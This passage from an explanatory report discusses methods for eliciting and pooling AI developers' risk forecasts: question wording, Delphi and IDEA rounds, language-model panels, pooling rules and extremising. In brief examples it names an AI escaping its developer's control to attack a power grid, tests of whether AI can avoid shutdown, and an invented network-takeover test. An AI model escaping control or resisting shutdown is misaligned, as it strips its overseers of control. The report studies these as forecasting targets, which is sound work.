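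LEAP's answers about METR's "time horizon" may show a similar effect. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that it can complete at a given success rate. In April 2026 the best model's horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long the longest horizon would be by the end of the year, and the public's median answer was three hours. At that pace a model would reach eight hours around the end of 2027, but the public's median date for eight hours was 2037. The experts' median answer for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, a pace that would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but their median date was 2030. The ten-year gap in the public's answers suggests that many respondents never compared their two answers, although people may expect progress to slow down, and medians from separate questions needn't fit together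 exactly.

If every developer gave its dates for 10%, 50% and 90% probability, the organiser could fit a curve to them, work out the probability for any fixed date and ask the developer to confirm it. A developer that rejected the 63% in the example would have to change its dates or explain why the curve was wrong.

Small differences in the description of the event can matter even more. Grace and colleagues also asked when all occupations would become fully automatable. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, one would expect them to be able to do every job, yet the two descriptions produced very different dates:

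| Survey | "High-level machine intelligence" (every task), 50% chance by | "Full automation of labour" (every occupation), 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that AI Impacts collected the 2024 survey's answers that December and published them in September 2026. The forecast dates for the two descriptions were still 56 years apart, while the date for high-level machine intelligence had moved by only five years since the previous survey. If a developer's questionnaire switched from "tasks" to "occupations" between rounds, the new wording could obscure any real change of opinion.

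Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents considered four jobs, including surgeon and lorry driver, and thought of one that machines would be among the last to take over. They may also have pictured employers adopting the machines, although the question was about what would be feasible. So the organiser should keep the wording, instructions and order of questions the same from round to round.

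Not every change of wording has such a large effect. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of a question about human extinction, one of them limited to the next hundred years, according to its *FAQ*. The 2023 medians were all 5% or 10%. The general version asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Its median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but its mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Many people answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

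With only ten developers, an organiser can't compare two wordings by assigning them at random, because each would get five answers and one unusual company could account for the whole difference. The organiser can test the wordings on a few hundred outsiders first. AI Impacts had test respondents say aloud what they thought each question meant as they took the survey. Doing this for an hour with someone from each developer would probably uncover more misunderstandings than a page of definitions.

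### From a vague cyber question to a resolvable one

Suppose the organiser first writes, "How likely is a serious AI cyber incident in the near future?" One respondent might think of a wave of convincing scam emails next year, and another of a blackout within ten years. Their answers can't be compared, and nobody could say later who was right.

A second draft is better: "What is the probability that your company will have a model that can break into a well-defended network by the end of 2027?" It specifies a date, a capability and whose model counts. But a security engineer may take "a well-defended network" to mean a bank's, while an evaluator thinks of a test network with no staff watching it. "Can" might mean succeeding in one of a hundred attempts or in ninety.

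A third draft replaces these words with a test in which the model must take over a specified network in at least three of ten attempts, without human help and with its safeguards off. The draft still doesn't say who runs the test or who settles disputes. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds for AI systems. Outsiders should also be able to verify the events in a forecast, since a developer shouldn't be the only judge of its own prediction.

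The finished question could read as follows, with an invented test and laboratory:

> What is the probability that, on 31 December 2027, your company will have at least one AI model, released or unreleased, that passes the Common Network Test? A model passes if it gains administrator rights on the central server of the test network in at least three of ten attempts of up to 48 hours each. Nobody may help it after the opening instruction. The testers switch off any safeguards that would make it refuse. They use version 1.0 of the network, with monitoring software running and two trained defenders on duty. By 31 January 2028, your company will give the Common Test Laboratory access to the model that it considered its strongest at cyber offence on 31 December 2027. The laboratory's signed report, due by 31 March 2028, is the data source for this question. Three security specialists, whom the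 organiser named before the round and none of whom works for a developer, will adjudicate by majority vote by 30 April 2028. If your company does not provide a model, they will record the result as "unresolved", not as "no".

The last sentence prevents a company from making a high forecast look like a false alarm by withholding its model. Because the version of the network is fixed, an upgrade halfway through the year can't change what developers have predicted.

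Even a careful rule produces near misses. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute ruled that this didn't count, because the models had already been released. The ruling followed the text, but a reader who only wanted to know whether governments would intervene might think the event had happened. Before sending out a question, the organiser should invent a few such cases, decide whether each would count, and add the decisions to the wording.

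Making a question more precise also hides some disagreements. The evaluator and the engineer in the earlier example disagreed about whether success on test networks carries over to real ones. The finished question doesn't cover that, so they may now give the same number. A second question could reveal the disagreement: if a model passes the test, how likely is it to succeed against the network of a typical large bank?

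Asking about an existing statistic would avoid the need to run a test. LEAP used losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI, which rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2031, the median expert predicted $46 billion with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. Anyone can check such a forecast against the published total. But the total includes crimes that involve no AI, and it can rise just because more victims come forward, so this question works better as an addition to the capability question than as a replacement.

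### Very small probabilities

Ordinary questionnaires work badly when answers are far below 1%, as they may be for the worst harms. Suppose ten developers each believe that the risk of some catastrophe is 0.1%, but the form accepts only whole percentages. Five write 0% and five write 1%. The mean is 0.5%, five times what each of them believes. Allowing decimals fixes the rounding problem, but careless answers still tend to push the mean up because an answer can't go below zero. If nine developers write 0.1% and the tenth writes 5% to mean "very unlikely", the mean is 0.59%.

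AI Impacts discusses the worry that people who aren't used to probabilities say 5% when they mean something closer to 0.01%. The agreement between its question variants doesn't rule this out, because someone who uses 5% as a figure of speech may do so every time. Answers also vary widely between people. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compared AI models' answers to the general extinction question with those of 1,321 researchers from the 2023 survey. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. Some of this spread is real disagreement, but we can't tell from the numbers alone how much comes from people using the scale differently.

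Many people read both 0.1% and 0.0001% as "almost nothing". One remedy is for the organiser to show respondents a list of reference odds that they can picture, and let them answer in the form "1 in ...". Coin tosses are a neutral choice for this list. The chance of seven heads in a row is 1 in 128, ten heads about 1 in 1,000, and twenty about 1 in a million. The difference between ten heads and twenty is easy to see, so respondents can compare the risk with something they understand instead of picking a percentage because it looks small.

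The list can distort answers too. If most of its examples are rarer than 1 in 10,000, respondents may conclude that the organiser expects tiny numbers. The list should also include likely events, such as a coin landing heads, and stay the same in every round. The organiser could test how much the format matters by giving half of an outside panel percentages and the other half reference odds.

Splitting a small probability into steps can also help. A developer might put the chance of a dangerous capability at 30%, the chance that someone tries to misuse it at 10%, and the chance that the attempt causes mass casualties at 5%. Multiplying these gives 0.15%. If the developer's direct answer was 3%, it should work out which of the four numbers it doesn't believe. The product leaves out any route to disaster that nobody thought of, so it isn't automatically the better estimate.

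### Spreading 100 points over five levels

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts for a Delphi study, in which people answer in rounds and see the group's anonymous answers in between. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030 (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic). This avoided asking them for a single small probability. Assuming companies and governments took no extra measures against AI risks, the experts on average gave "catastrophic" 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and over 5% for each of the 24 risks.

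The format may have skewed the estimates, because people's probabilities vary with how a questionnaire divides up the possibilities. Psychologists call this partition dependence. Respondents seem to start by giving every box an equal probability and then adjust too little. With five boxes, that starting point is 20%, which is close to the highest figures in the study.

Equal shares can't be the whole explanation. An expert who put 20 points in each box would have an average severity of 3 on the scale from 1 to 5, but the five most severe risks averaged 3.44 to 3.49. The experts also distinguished between risks and between scenarios. For competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers or states that leads to unsafe systems, the catastrophic share fell from 16.6% to 7% when they assumed pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks, even though the boxes were the same in both scenarios.

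A weaker pull would still matter. Suppose the format moves every answer a quarter of the way from the expert's considered estimate towards 20%. A considered estimate of 22% would then appear as 21.5%, but one of 2.7% would appear as 7%. If the pull is the same for all the risks, it can't be much stronger than that, because even a considered estimate of zero would appear as 7% once the pull reached 35% of the way. The highest figures are therefore fairly safe from this distortion, but the claim that every risk has at least a 5% chance of catastrophe is much more exposed to it.

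The published figures can't show whether there was any such pull, because all the experts used the same five levels. An organiser could find out by giving half of an outside panel six levels, with "catastrophic" divided into one to ten million deaths and more than ten million. If the format has no effect, the shares for these two levels should add up to the other half's share for "catastrophic". With the quarter-way pull, an answer of 7% with five levels would become about 10% with six, even with no change in opinion.

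Severity levels also need to be defined without gaps. After a pilot, Saeri and colleagues raised the minimum financial loss for "catastrophic" from $10 billion to $100 billion but left the upper limit of "severe" at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion belongs to neither level. Some of their risks also overlap. They point out that an AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The Code's four risks overlap too, since an AI system that escapes its developer's control and attacks a power grid is an example of both loss of control and cyber offence. The organiser has to tell developers whether to count such an event under one risk or both.

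## Collecting, discussing and revising the estimates

The organiser could ask each respondent once, which keeps the answers independent but leaves misunderstandings uncorrected. Or it could hold a meeting and ask for a joint figure, which would clear up misunderstandings but give the most senior or stubborn person too much influence. The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol are compromises in which people answer alone, learn something from the others, and answer alone again.

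### The Delphi method and IDEA

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. As Lorenz and Fritz explain in *Scalable Delphi* (2026), experts give written reasons with their estimates. After each round, a facilitator sends them an anonymous summary of where the group agrees, where it disagrees and why some answers are unusual. The rounds continue until the answers converge.

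Answers can converge because people have learned something or because they are tired of being the odd one out, and this stopping rule can't distinguish the two because the numbers look the same.

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts look into a question and estimate alone, discuss their first estimates, and then estimate alone again. The organiser combines the second estimates with a formula, so the experts don't have to agree. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) says the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking.

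*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites research in which sharing information made Delphi-style forecasts more accurate, and early studies in which IDEA did well compared with prediction markets. Neither finding is about commercial rivals, who can share much less. IDEA still suits the European plan better than a traditional Delphi, because developers know different things and some of their disagreement should remain after the round.

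### One round from start to finish

A round could take eight weeks. In the first week, the organiser sends every respondent the same briefing pack, with the questions, the resolution criteria, published test results and any relevant historical frequencies. The pack should leave out other people's forecasts, because respondents would tend to stay close to them (anchoring).

An introductory meeting lets respondents object to the questions before anyone answers them. In *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, a study of African wildlife that used IDEA, the experts' comments at such a meeting often led the organisers to regroup the species they were asking about.

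Practice questions follow in the second week. Respondents might give 90% ranges for ten quantities that the organiser already knows. Someone whose ranges contain only five of the ten answers is overconfident and can give wider ranges on the real questions. A practice question in the same format as the real ones also shows which respondents have misread it. In their pilot, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues had to exclude two experts because conversations after the workshop confirmed that they had misunderstood the question.

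In weeks three and four, respondents submit their first estimates with written reasons, without seeing anyone else's. This helps keep them from anchoring on other people's numbers or deferring to well-known colleagues or larger companies. Suppose five developers estimate the chance that at least one company will have a model that passes the invented network test by the end of 2027. They answer 10%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 80%, a mean of 33%.

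In week five, the organiser sends an anonymous summary that gives the arguments before the numbers. In week six, the respondents discuss it in a meeting led by someone who doesn't work for a developer. They learn that the respondent who said 10% had assumed the model's safeguards would be on, although in the question they are off. The respondent who said 20% hadn't seen a recently published test result.

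Respondents revise their estimates privately in week seven, so none of them has to change or defend an estimate in front of competitors. The first two respondents both move to 30%, and the mean rises to 39%. The respondent who said 80% knows about an unreleased model but can't mention it, and stays at 80%. If the organiser had continued until the estimates converged, that respondent might have given in, and the forecast would have lost the most valuable information any respondent had.

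The round closes at the end of week eight. The organiser should set an earlier cut-off date for evidence. Otherwise, if a company releases a powerful model in the final week, some participants will take it into account in their answers and others won't.

### Asking for a range

For quantities, organisers who use IDEA ask each respondent for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* lists this kind of interval question among IDEA's techniques against anchoring, domination by one person and overconfidence. Respondents choose their own level of confidence because people asked for, say, a 90% range often make it too narrow.

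Suppose evaluators are asked what percentage of the tasks in a fixed cyber test a developer's best model will complete on 31 December 2027. One evaluator gives 40% as the lowest value, 80% as the highest and 65% as the best guess, and is 60% confident that the result will fall in this range. A colleague might give a range with 90% confidence, so the organiser has to convert both ranges to a common confidence level, such as 80%, before comparing them.

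A simple way to do this is to stretch each side of the range in proportion to the confidence. Going from 60% to 80% confidence means multiplying each side by 80/60, or about 1.33. The lowest value moves from 25 to 33 points below the best guess, and the highest moves from 15 to 20 points above it. The evaluator's 80% range therefore runs from 32% to 85%.

This rule probably makes the range too narrow. If the evaluator's uncertainty follows a bell curve, the multiplier should be about 1.52, which gives a range of 27% to 88%. Stretching the range can also produce impossible values, such as a success rate below zero, which the organiser has to cut off. The organiser should publish its rule and keep the original answers so that others can try a different rule.

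Asking for a range works less well for the probability of a single event. If a respondent puts the chance that a model passes a test at "between 20% and 50%", nobody can check later whether the true probability was in that range, because the model either passes or fails. For such questions it is better to ask for one probability and judge from the written reasons how firmly the respondent holds it.

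### SaferAI's experience with IDEA

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has used IDEA twice to estimate how much AI helps cybercriminals. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues ran the pilot as a two-hour online workshop. They invited twenty experts, eleven accepted, and seven answered every question. The experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware with an AI model's help if a particular task was the hardest the model could solve in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. They did this for five tasks, with 7.5 minutes to answer alone, five to discuss and 2.5 to revise.

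The organisers told all the experts that the chance without AI was 25%. The estimates rose to 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and to 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest challenges. The experts worked in two groups, because groups of more than five tend not to use everyone's opinion, and the organisers separated colleagues from the same organisation. According to Lorenz and Fritz, the two groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, although both had the same materials. With so few people, the estimates depend heavily on who is in which group.

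The second study was much more demanding. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part. The experts considered a gang of about ten people that attacks small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They estimated ten quantities at each of five levels of AI capability, 50 estimates in all. The quantities included the number of gangs, the chance of success at each step of an attack and the size of the ransom. Each estimate consisted of the four numbers and a written reason, so an expert who completed both rounds gave 400 numbers.

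The experts worked in their own time, and superforecasters led a discussion in an online workshop between the rounds. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) say in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that one such risk model takes each expert up to a month of part-time work. SaferAI built nine of these models but used human experts for only one. The experts left blank about 13% of the spaces for written reasons. A questionnaire for developers would have to be far shorter.

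Some answers were odd. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the figure for attacks without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure, and another gave the same estimate for all five levels of capability. An organiser can catch such answers with an automatic check after the first round and ask the respondents whether they meant them.

Between the rounds, the differences between the experts' answers shrank by about a quarter, from 0.73 to 0.55, on one measure that Lorenz and Fritz calculated. Yet the experts mentioned the group's average or feedback in only 0.6% of their written reasons. Some may have changed their answers because of a good argument, and others because they didn't want to stand out, which is herding. To tell these apart, the organiser could require everyone who changes an answer to name the argument or fact that changed it. People may invent a reason, but the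 organiser should be suspicious of an answer that moves towards the average without one.

The experts still disagreed widely after the workshop about whether a model that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom. Some pointed out that a model's skills used to improve together, but newer training methods can produce models that are very strong at technical work and not much better at writing than earlier ones. More rounds would not have settled this disagreement, but testing AI models as negotiators might.

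### Two months of debate with little convergence

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested how far discussion can narrow disagreement about AI risk by running an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 22 participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating, online and in video calls. Nine superforecasters and two experts in the field were sceptical about AI risk. The other eleven participants were experts who were worried about it. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

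The main question was how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation doesn't recover.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% |

The worried group's median fell by a fifth, but discussion was not the only reason. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so partly because AI risk had begun to get more attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

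Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. Different expectations for the next few years don't explain much of it either. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find that AI systems could operate on their own and avoid being shut down. By the participants' own forecasts, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant.

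The sceptics and the worried group continued to disagree about how soon AI will far surpass people, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. They disagreed because the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. When the question covered a thousand years and a wider range of harms, including very low human wellbeing, their median forecasts were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group.

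The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so developers might converge more than they did, especially on questions about the next year or two. But the medians barely moved over 8 weeks and 31 to 80 hours per person, so a two-hour meeting won't settle deep disagreements. The organiser should use the meeting to correct mistakes and identify the points in dispute, then publish the spread of answers as well as the average.

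### What rival companies can discuss

Respondents to the European forecast would be competitors, and competition law limits what they may tell one another about their plans. They can probably discuss the wording of a question, published test results, past cyberattacks and general arguments, such as whether success on a test network carries over to real ones. They should not discuss release dates, the size and timing of training runs, the abilities of unreleased models or decisions about safeguards. A lawyer should check the agenda and attend the meeting.

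Written reasons are harder to share because the best ones contain confidential details about unreleased models. A respondent might write, "Our next model finishes training in March, and an early version already passed the test in two of ten attempts." The organiser could change this to "One respondent has test results that suggest rapid progress", but the others may still guess the company. A safer version would be "Some respondents expect larger training runs to produce most of next year's progress, while others expect it to come from better tools around existing models."

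A safe summary reveals no secrets but gives the other respondents little reason to change their answers. So the organiser should write the summary in its own words, which also hides each respondent's writing style, and let each respondent veto any sentence that draws on their reasons before the summary is sent out.

How much respondents should learn from one another also depends on the question. If everyone is estimating the chance that at least one company will reach a capability, someone else's 80% is a reason to raise your own 20%, since that person may know something you don't. A competitor's 80% is much weaker evidence when each developer is forecasting only its own models. For those questions, the organiser could share clarifications and general arguments in the first summary but withhold the estimates until the round closes. Respondents could then correct mistakes without seeing an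 average they might move towards.

### Once or twice a year

The plan from March 2026 was to hold two rounds a year, and the best argument for that is the pace of AI progress. Barrett and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, solved about 20% of the Cybench tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 60% by that autumn. A forecast from early 2025 would have been badly out of date before an annual round replaced it.

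Delphi exercises take up a lot of staff time, and the people who know most about unreleased models are also the ones the companies can least spare. Lorenz and Fritz cite an estimate that a three-round Delphi takes three to four months, so running two a year would keep respondents busy for six to eight months. If four people at each of ten developers spent 15 hours on a two-round procedure, it would take 600 hours in total, or 1,200 hours a year if run twice.

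Respondents may also be more tempted to copy the last published figure when rounds are frequent. Suppose that figure was 30% and everyone now believes 50%, but each respondent moves only halfway from the old figure to their own belief. An annual round would give 40%. Half-yearly rounds would give 40% after six months and 45% after a year, which is closer to what respondents believe. But if the shorter gap made respondents copy more, so that they moved only a quarter of the way in each round, the figure after a year would be about 39%, slightly further from their belief than the annual round's 40%.

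To find out whether this is happening, the organiser could withhold the results of a few randomly chosen questions for a year. If answers to these questions changed much more between rounds than answers to the others, respondents would probably be copying. With only a handful of questions, the evidence would be weak at first. Respondents should also write their new estimate before looking up their old one.

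The best schedule seems to be a full round with discussion once a year and a short round six months later that repeats the most important questions without a meeting. If the short round takes each person three hours, the yearly total falls from 1,200 hours to 720. However, the lack of discussion in the short round could cause a difference between the two rounds. The organiser should therefore compare the short round's estimates with the first estimates from the full round, which respondents also made before any discussion.

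### Panels of language models

Lorenz and Fritz propose a much cheaper panel made up entirely of AI language models. They give one model five roles, such as a malware analyst and a specialist in criminal groups, and ask for an estimate and reasons in each role. Another instance of the model writes an anonymous summary, and the five then revise their estimates. Repeating SaferAI's ransomware study this way took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

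To test accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI system's score on a cyber benchmark and had a panel predict it in a single round from the other systems' scores. The two models' predictions were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the other scores. But when Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the systems and benchmarks, the predictions were much worse, and on two of the three benchmarks they were no better than noise. The panels' accuracy depended on information about named systems, so they can't replace a developer's knowledge of an unreleased one.

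The models' estimates were close to people's on some questions and far from them on others. On the questions from SaferAI's pilot, GPT-5.1's panel differed from one of the human groups by 5 points on average, less than the two human groups differed from each other. In the ransomware study, both panels came close to the human medians for probabilities but not always for counts. Given a baseline of 10 active gangs without AI, the median human estimate with the most capable AI was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Claude Opus 4.1's was 175. By contrast, Barrett and colleagues' simulated experts, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave estimates of quantities up to 70% lower than the human ones, so an organiser can't correct for the bias because its direction changes from model to model.

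Five roles played by the same model also don't provide five independent opinions. In the ransomware study, estimates from different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average in the first round and by 0.5 after the summary. Estimates from the same role on two different models differed by 4.8 points at first and by 4.4 afterwards. A panel that uses several models therefore gives a better idea of the uncertainty than one model in many roles.

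The panels also gave a clear example of herding. One question was about the average ransom, and the briefing gave a figure of $550,000 for victims who pay. It also said that 30% of victims pay. The question was about the $550,000 figure, but four of the five Claude panellists multiplied it by 30% and started from about $165,000. The fifth read the question correctly and answered $575,000. After a summary that gave the mean as $254,000 and described one estimate as "notably higher", the fifth panellist lowered its answer to $275,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all the panellists started close to $550,000.

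An organiser could use such panels to look for ambiguous wording before each round, and to get a rough update when important news arrives between rounds. It should publish any estimates from the panels separately from the developers' answers, and it shouldn't send developers' confidential reasons to a model that runs on a competitor's servers. It could instead run GLM-5 or Kimi K2.5 on its own computers, since anyone can download them. Both predicted the benchmark scores about as well as GPT-5.1 and Claude, but they came out after the benchmarks, so their training data may include some of the scores.

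## Combining the answers into one estimate

Suppose six developers estimate the probability that at least one company will have a model that passes the invented network test by the end of 2027. After the last round, their answers are 2%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 20% and 60%. Four common rules for combining these answers into one estimate give results between 9% and 17.5%.

The mean, the median and the trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest answers, work directly with probabilities. The fourth rule, the geometric mean of odds, uses the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, or p / (1 − p). A probability of 20% becomes odds of 0.25 (one to four), and 60% becomes 1.5 (three to two). The organiser multiplies the six odds together, takes the sixth root and converts the result back into a probability.

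| Rule | Formula | Result | If the 60% were 95% | If the 2% were 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (p1 + p2 + … + p6) / 6 | 17.5% | 23.3% | 17.2% |
| Median | Halfway between the third and fourth answers | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Trimmed mean | (p2 + p3 + p4 + p5) / 4, with the answers in order | 10.75% | 10.75% | 10.75% |
| Geometric mean of odds | O = (o1 × o2 × … × o6)^(1/6), then O / (1 + O) | 11.1% | 16.1% | 4.9% |

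A high answer strongly affects the mean, but a very low one barely changes it. The geometric mean is sensitive to both. A developer that writes 0.01% to mean "very unlikely" can more than halve the geometric mean, and a single answer of 0% makes it 0% regardless of the other answers.

Organisers can prevent this by setting a floor. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) replaced answers of 0% with 0.1% and answers of 100% with 99.9% when comparing pooling rules. If the developer with the lowest answer had answered 0%, a floor of 0.1% would give a geometric mean of 7.1%, and a floor of 1% would give 10%. Because the floor affects the result, the organiser should choose it before seeing any answers.

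A vague answer among confident ones shifts the geometric mean of the odds less than it shifts the mean of the probabilities. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an AI system that makes five separate forecasts for each question and pools them. If the forecast should be about 95% but one of the five runs fails and gives 50%, taking the mean lowers the result by about nine percentage points, while taking the geometric mean of the odds lowers it by only about four.

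### What each rule assumes about the evidence

The right rule for combining estimates depends on why the developers disagree. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) worked out the conditions under which common rules give exactly the right probability.

The mean is right when the answers describe alternative cases, only one of which applies. For example, a question about "Cambridge" might be equally likely to refer to the English city or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has a 30% chance of being true of one and an 80% chance of being true of the other, the overall probability is 55%. Using the mean for the six developers would assume that only one of them has the right picture of the world and that the organiser gives each a one-in-six chance of being that one.

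*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay in favour of the arithmetic mean, uses a similar case to challenge the popular habit of taking the geometric mean. One expert says 1%, another says 10%, and the person asking doesn't know which to trust. The geometric mean is 3.2%, while the arithmetic mean is 5.5%. If one expert is right and the other wrong, 5.5% is the correct answer.

The mean is too moderate when the forecasters have separate pieces of evidence about the same case. Suppose two forecasters both start from 50%, each sees different evidence, and each arrives at 80%. Someone who had seen both pieces would be more confident than either. Tammet and colleagues show that the odds should then be multiplied. An 80% forecast is odds of four to one, so the combined odds are sixteen to one, or about 94%. This requires the two pieces of evidence to be independent given the outcome,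 and both forecasters to be well calibrated.

If the forecasters start from a probability other than 50%, multiplying their odds counts the starting point once for each of them, and the organiser has to divide out the repeats. With six developers, this means dividing the product of their odds by the starting odds five times. The result then depends enormously on the starting point:

- From 50%, the six answers combine to about four in a million.
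- From 10%, they combine to 19%.
- From 5%, they combine to 91%.

An answer of 8% is evidence against the event if the forecaster started from 10%, but evidence for it if they started from 5%. Adding up six such shifts as if they were independent moves the combined estimate much further in the same direction. This rule is unusable for developers because nobody knows what starting point they share, and their evidence is far from independent, since they read the same papers and run many of the same benchmarks.

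The geometric mean makes the opposite assumption, that everyone is repeating the same evidence. It is also exact when separately informed forecasters all exaggerate by the right amount. In Tammet and colleagues' example, two forecasters start from 50%, and each has evidence that justifies odds of four to one but claims sixteen to one. With six forecasters, each would have to raise its odds to the sixth power, which is hard to believe of any company.

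Using the median or the trimmed mean assumes that an answer far from the others is more likely to be a mistake than a sign of special knowledge. Careless answers tend to push the mean up when the true probability is close to zero. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes the matching effect near 100%, where careless answers pull the mean down. The median avoids this problem when there are many answers, but with only a few it depends more on who happens to reply.

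### Extremising

Forecasters who hold different parts of the evidence should be more confident as a group than they are individually. Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with a basket holding a normal coin and a two-headed one. Someone draws one at random, flips it and gets heads. The probability that it is the two-headed coin is now 2/3. If two forecasters both saw this flip, their pooled answer should still be 2/3. If each saw a different flip of the same coin and both flips landed heads, it should be 4/5. Each forecaster says 2/3 in either case, so the organiser can't tell from their answers which pooled figure is right.

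Extremising corrects for such missing evidence. It moves a pooled forecast away from 50%, usually by multiplying its log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds, which is zero at 50% and negative below it) by a factor greater than one. In the example, the six log odds average −2.08, or 11.1%. Multiplying that average by 1.5 gives −3.11, or 4.3%. Organisers can also extremise the mean probability, which the same factor would take from 17.5% to 8.9%.

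Baron and colleagues explain that this often works because forecasters who know they are missing information move their estimates towards 50%, so someone who would otherwise say 80% says 60%. That is sensible for each forecaster, but if many people with different information all say 60%, the group has good reason to give a higher figure. Baron and colleagues illustrate the transformation with a factor of 2.5. They also found cases in which the best factor was below one, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme.

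How much to extremise depends mainly on how much of the forecasters' information overlaps. Satopää and colleagues give a formula for forecasters who all have the same amount of information, with the same overlap between each pair. If six forecasters each have a fifth of all the relevant information and each pair shares 80% of what they have, the extremising factor is about 1.2. If each pair shares only half, it is about 1.9. A factor of 1.5 corresponds to an overlap of roughly 65%. These factors apply to a scale that closely resembles log odds. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) also concludes that the average forecast of close collaborators needs little extremising, while the average of forecasts from widely different sources needs a lot.

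According to Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, extremising should move a forecast away from what everyone would have said before seeing any particular evidence, which is rarely 50%. In Phoenix, Arizona, it rains on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain there is bolder than a 30% forecast, although it is closer to 50%.

For the six developers, this can reverse the direction of the correction. If they would all have said 5% before looking at the evidence, their pooled 11.1% is already an increase, and a factor of 1.5 raises it to 16%. If they would have said 50%, the same factor lowers it to 4.3%. Extremising raises the estimate whenever the starting point is below 11.1%. For a kind of event that has never happened, an organiser has no record like Phoenix's rainfall to consult, so it would have to choose the direction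 of the correction as well as its size.

### When one developer knows more than the others

The extremised estimate of 4.3% is lower than five of the six answers. That might be reasonable if all six developers had equally good evidence and most of it pointed towards "no". But the developer that said 60% may have an unreleased model that has already passed the test in several trial runs. If the other five rely on public evidence, which this developer has also read, then it knows everything they know and more, and the best pooled answer is its own 60%. Extremising pushes the estimate away from 50%, which in this case moves it further below 60%.

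The organiser usually won't know whether the sixth developer's 60% comes from better evidence or poor judgement. If it ignored that answer, its estimate would be 7.1%, the geometric mean of the other five. If it thought there was an even chance that the sixth developer had decisive evidence, it should average 60% and 7.1%, which gives about 34%. A one-in-five chance would give an estimate close to the simple mean of 17.5%.

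A factor of 1.5 is therefore hard to defend for this group. The formula from Satopää and colleagues assumes that every forecaster has the same amount of information, which is least likely to be true of companies with secret models. The organiser would do better to ask each respondent to state, with its answer, whether it relied on non-public information. If the developer at 60% says yes, that is a reason to take its answer seriously, though the information may still be poor.

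### Two meanings of "industry estimate"

So far the six developers have all judged the same event, so pooling their beliefs makes sense. If each developer instead estimates the chance that its own model will pass the test, the six answers concern six different events.

If those events are independent, the chance that none of the six models passes is the product of the six chances of failure:

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.92 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.247

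The chance that at least one passes is therefore about 75%. Even without independence, it is at least 60% if the most confident developer is right about itself. It can't be higher than the sum of the six probabilities, but they add up to 105%, so the upper limit is 100%.

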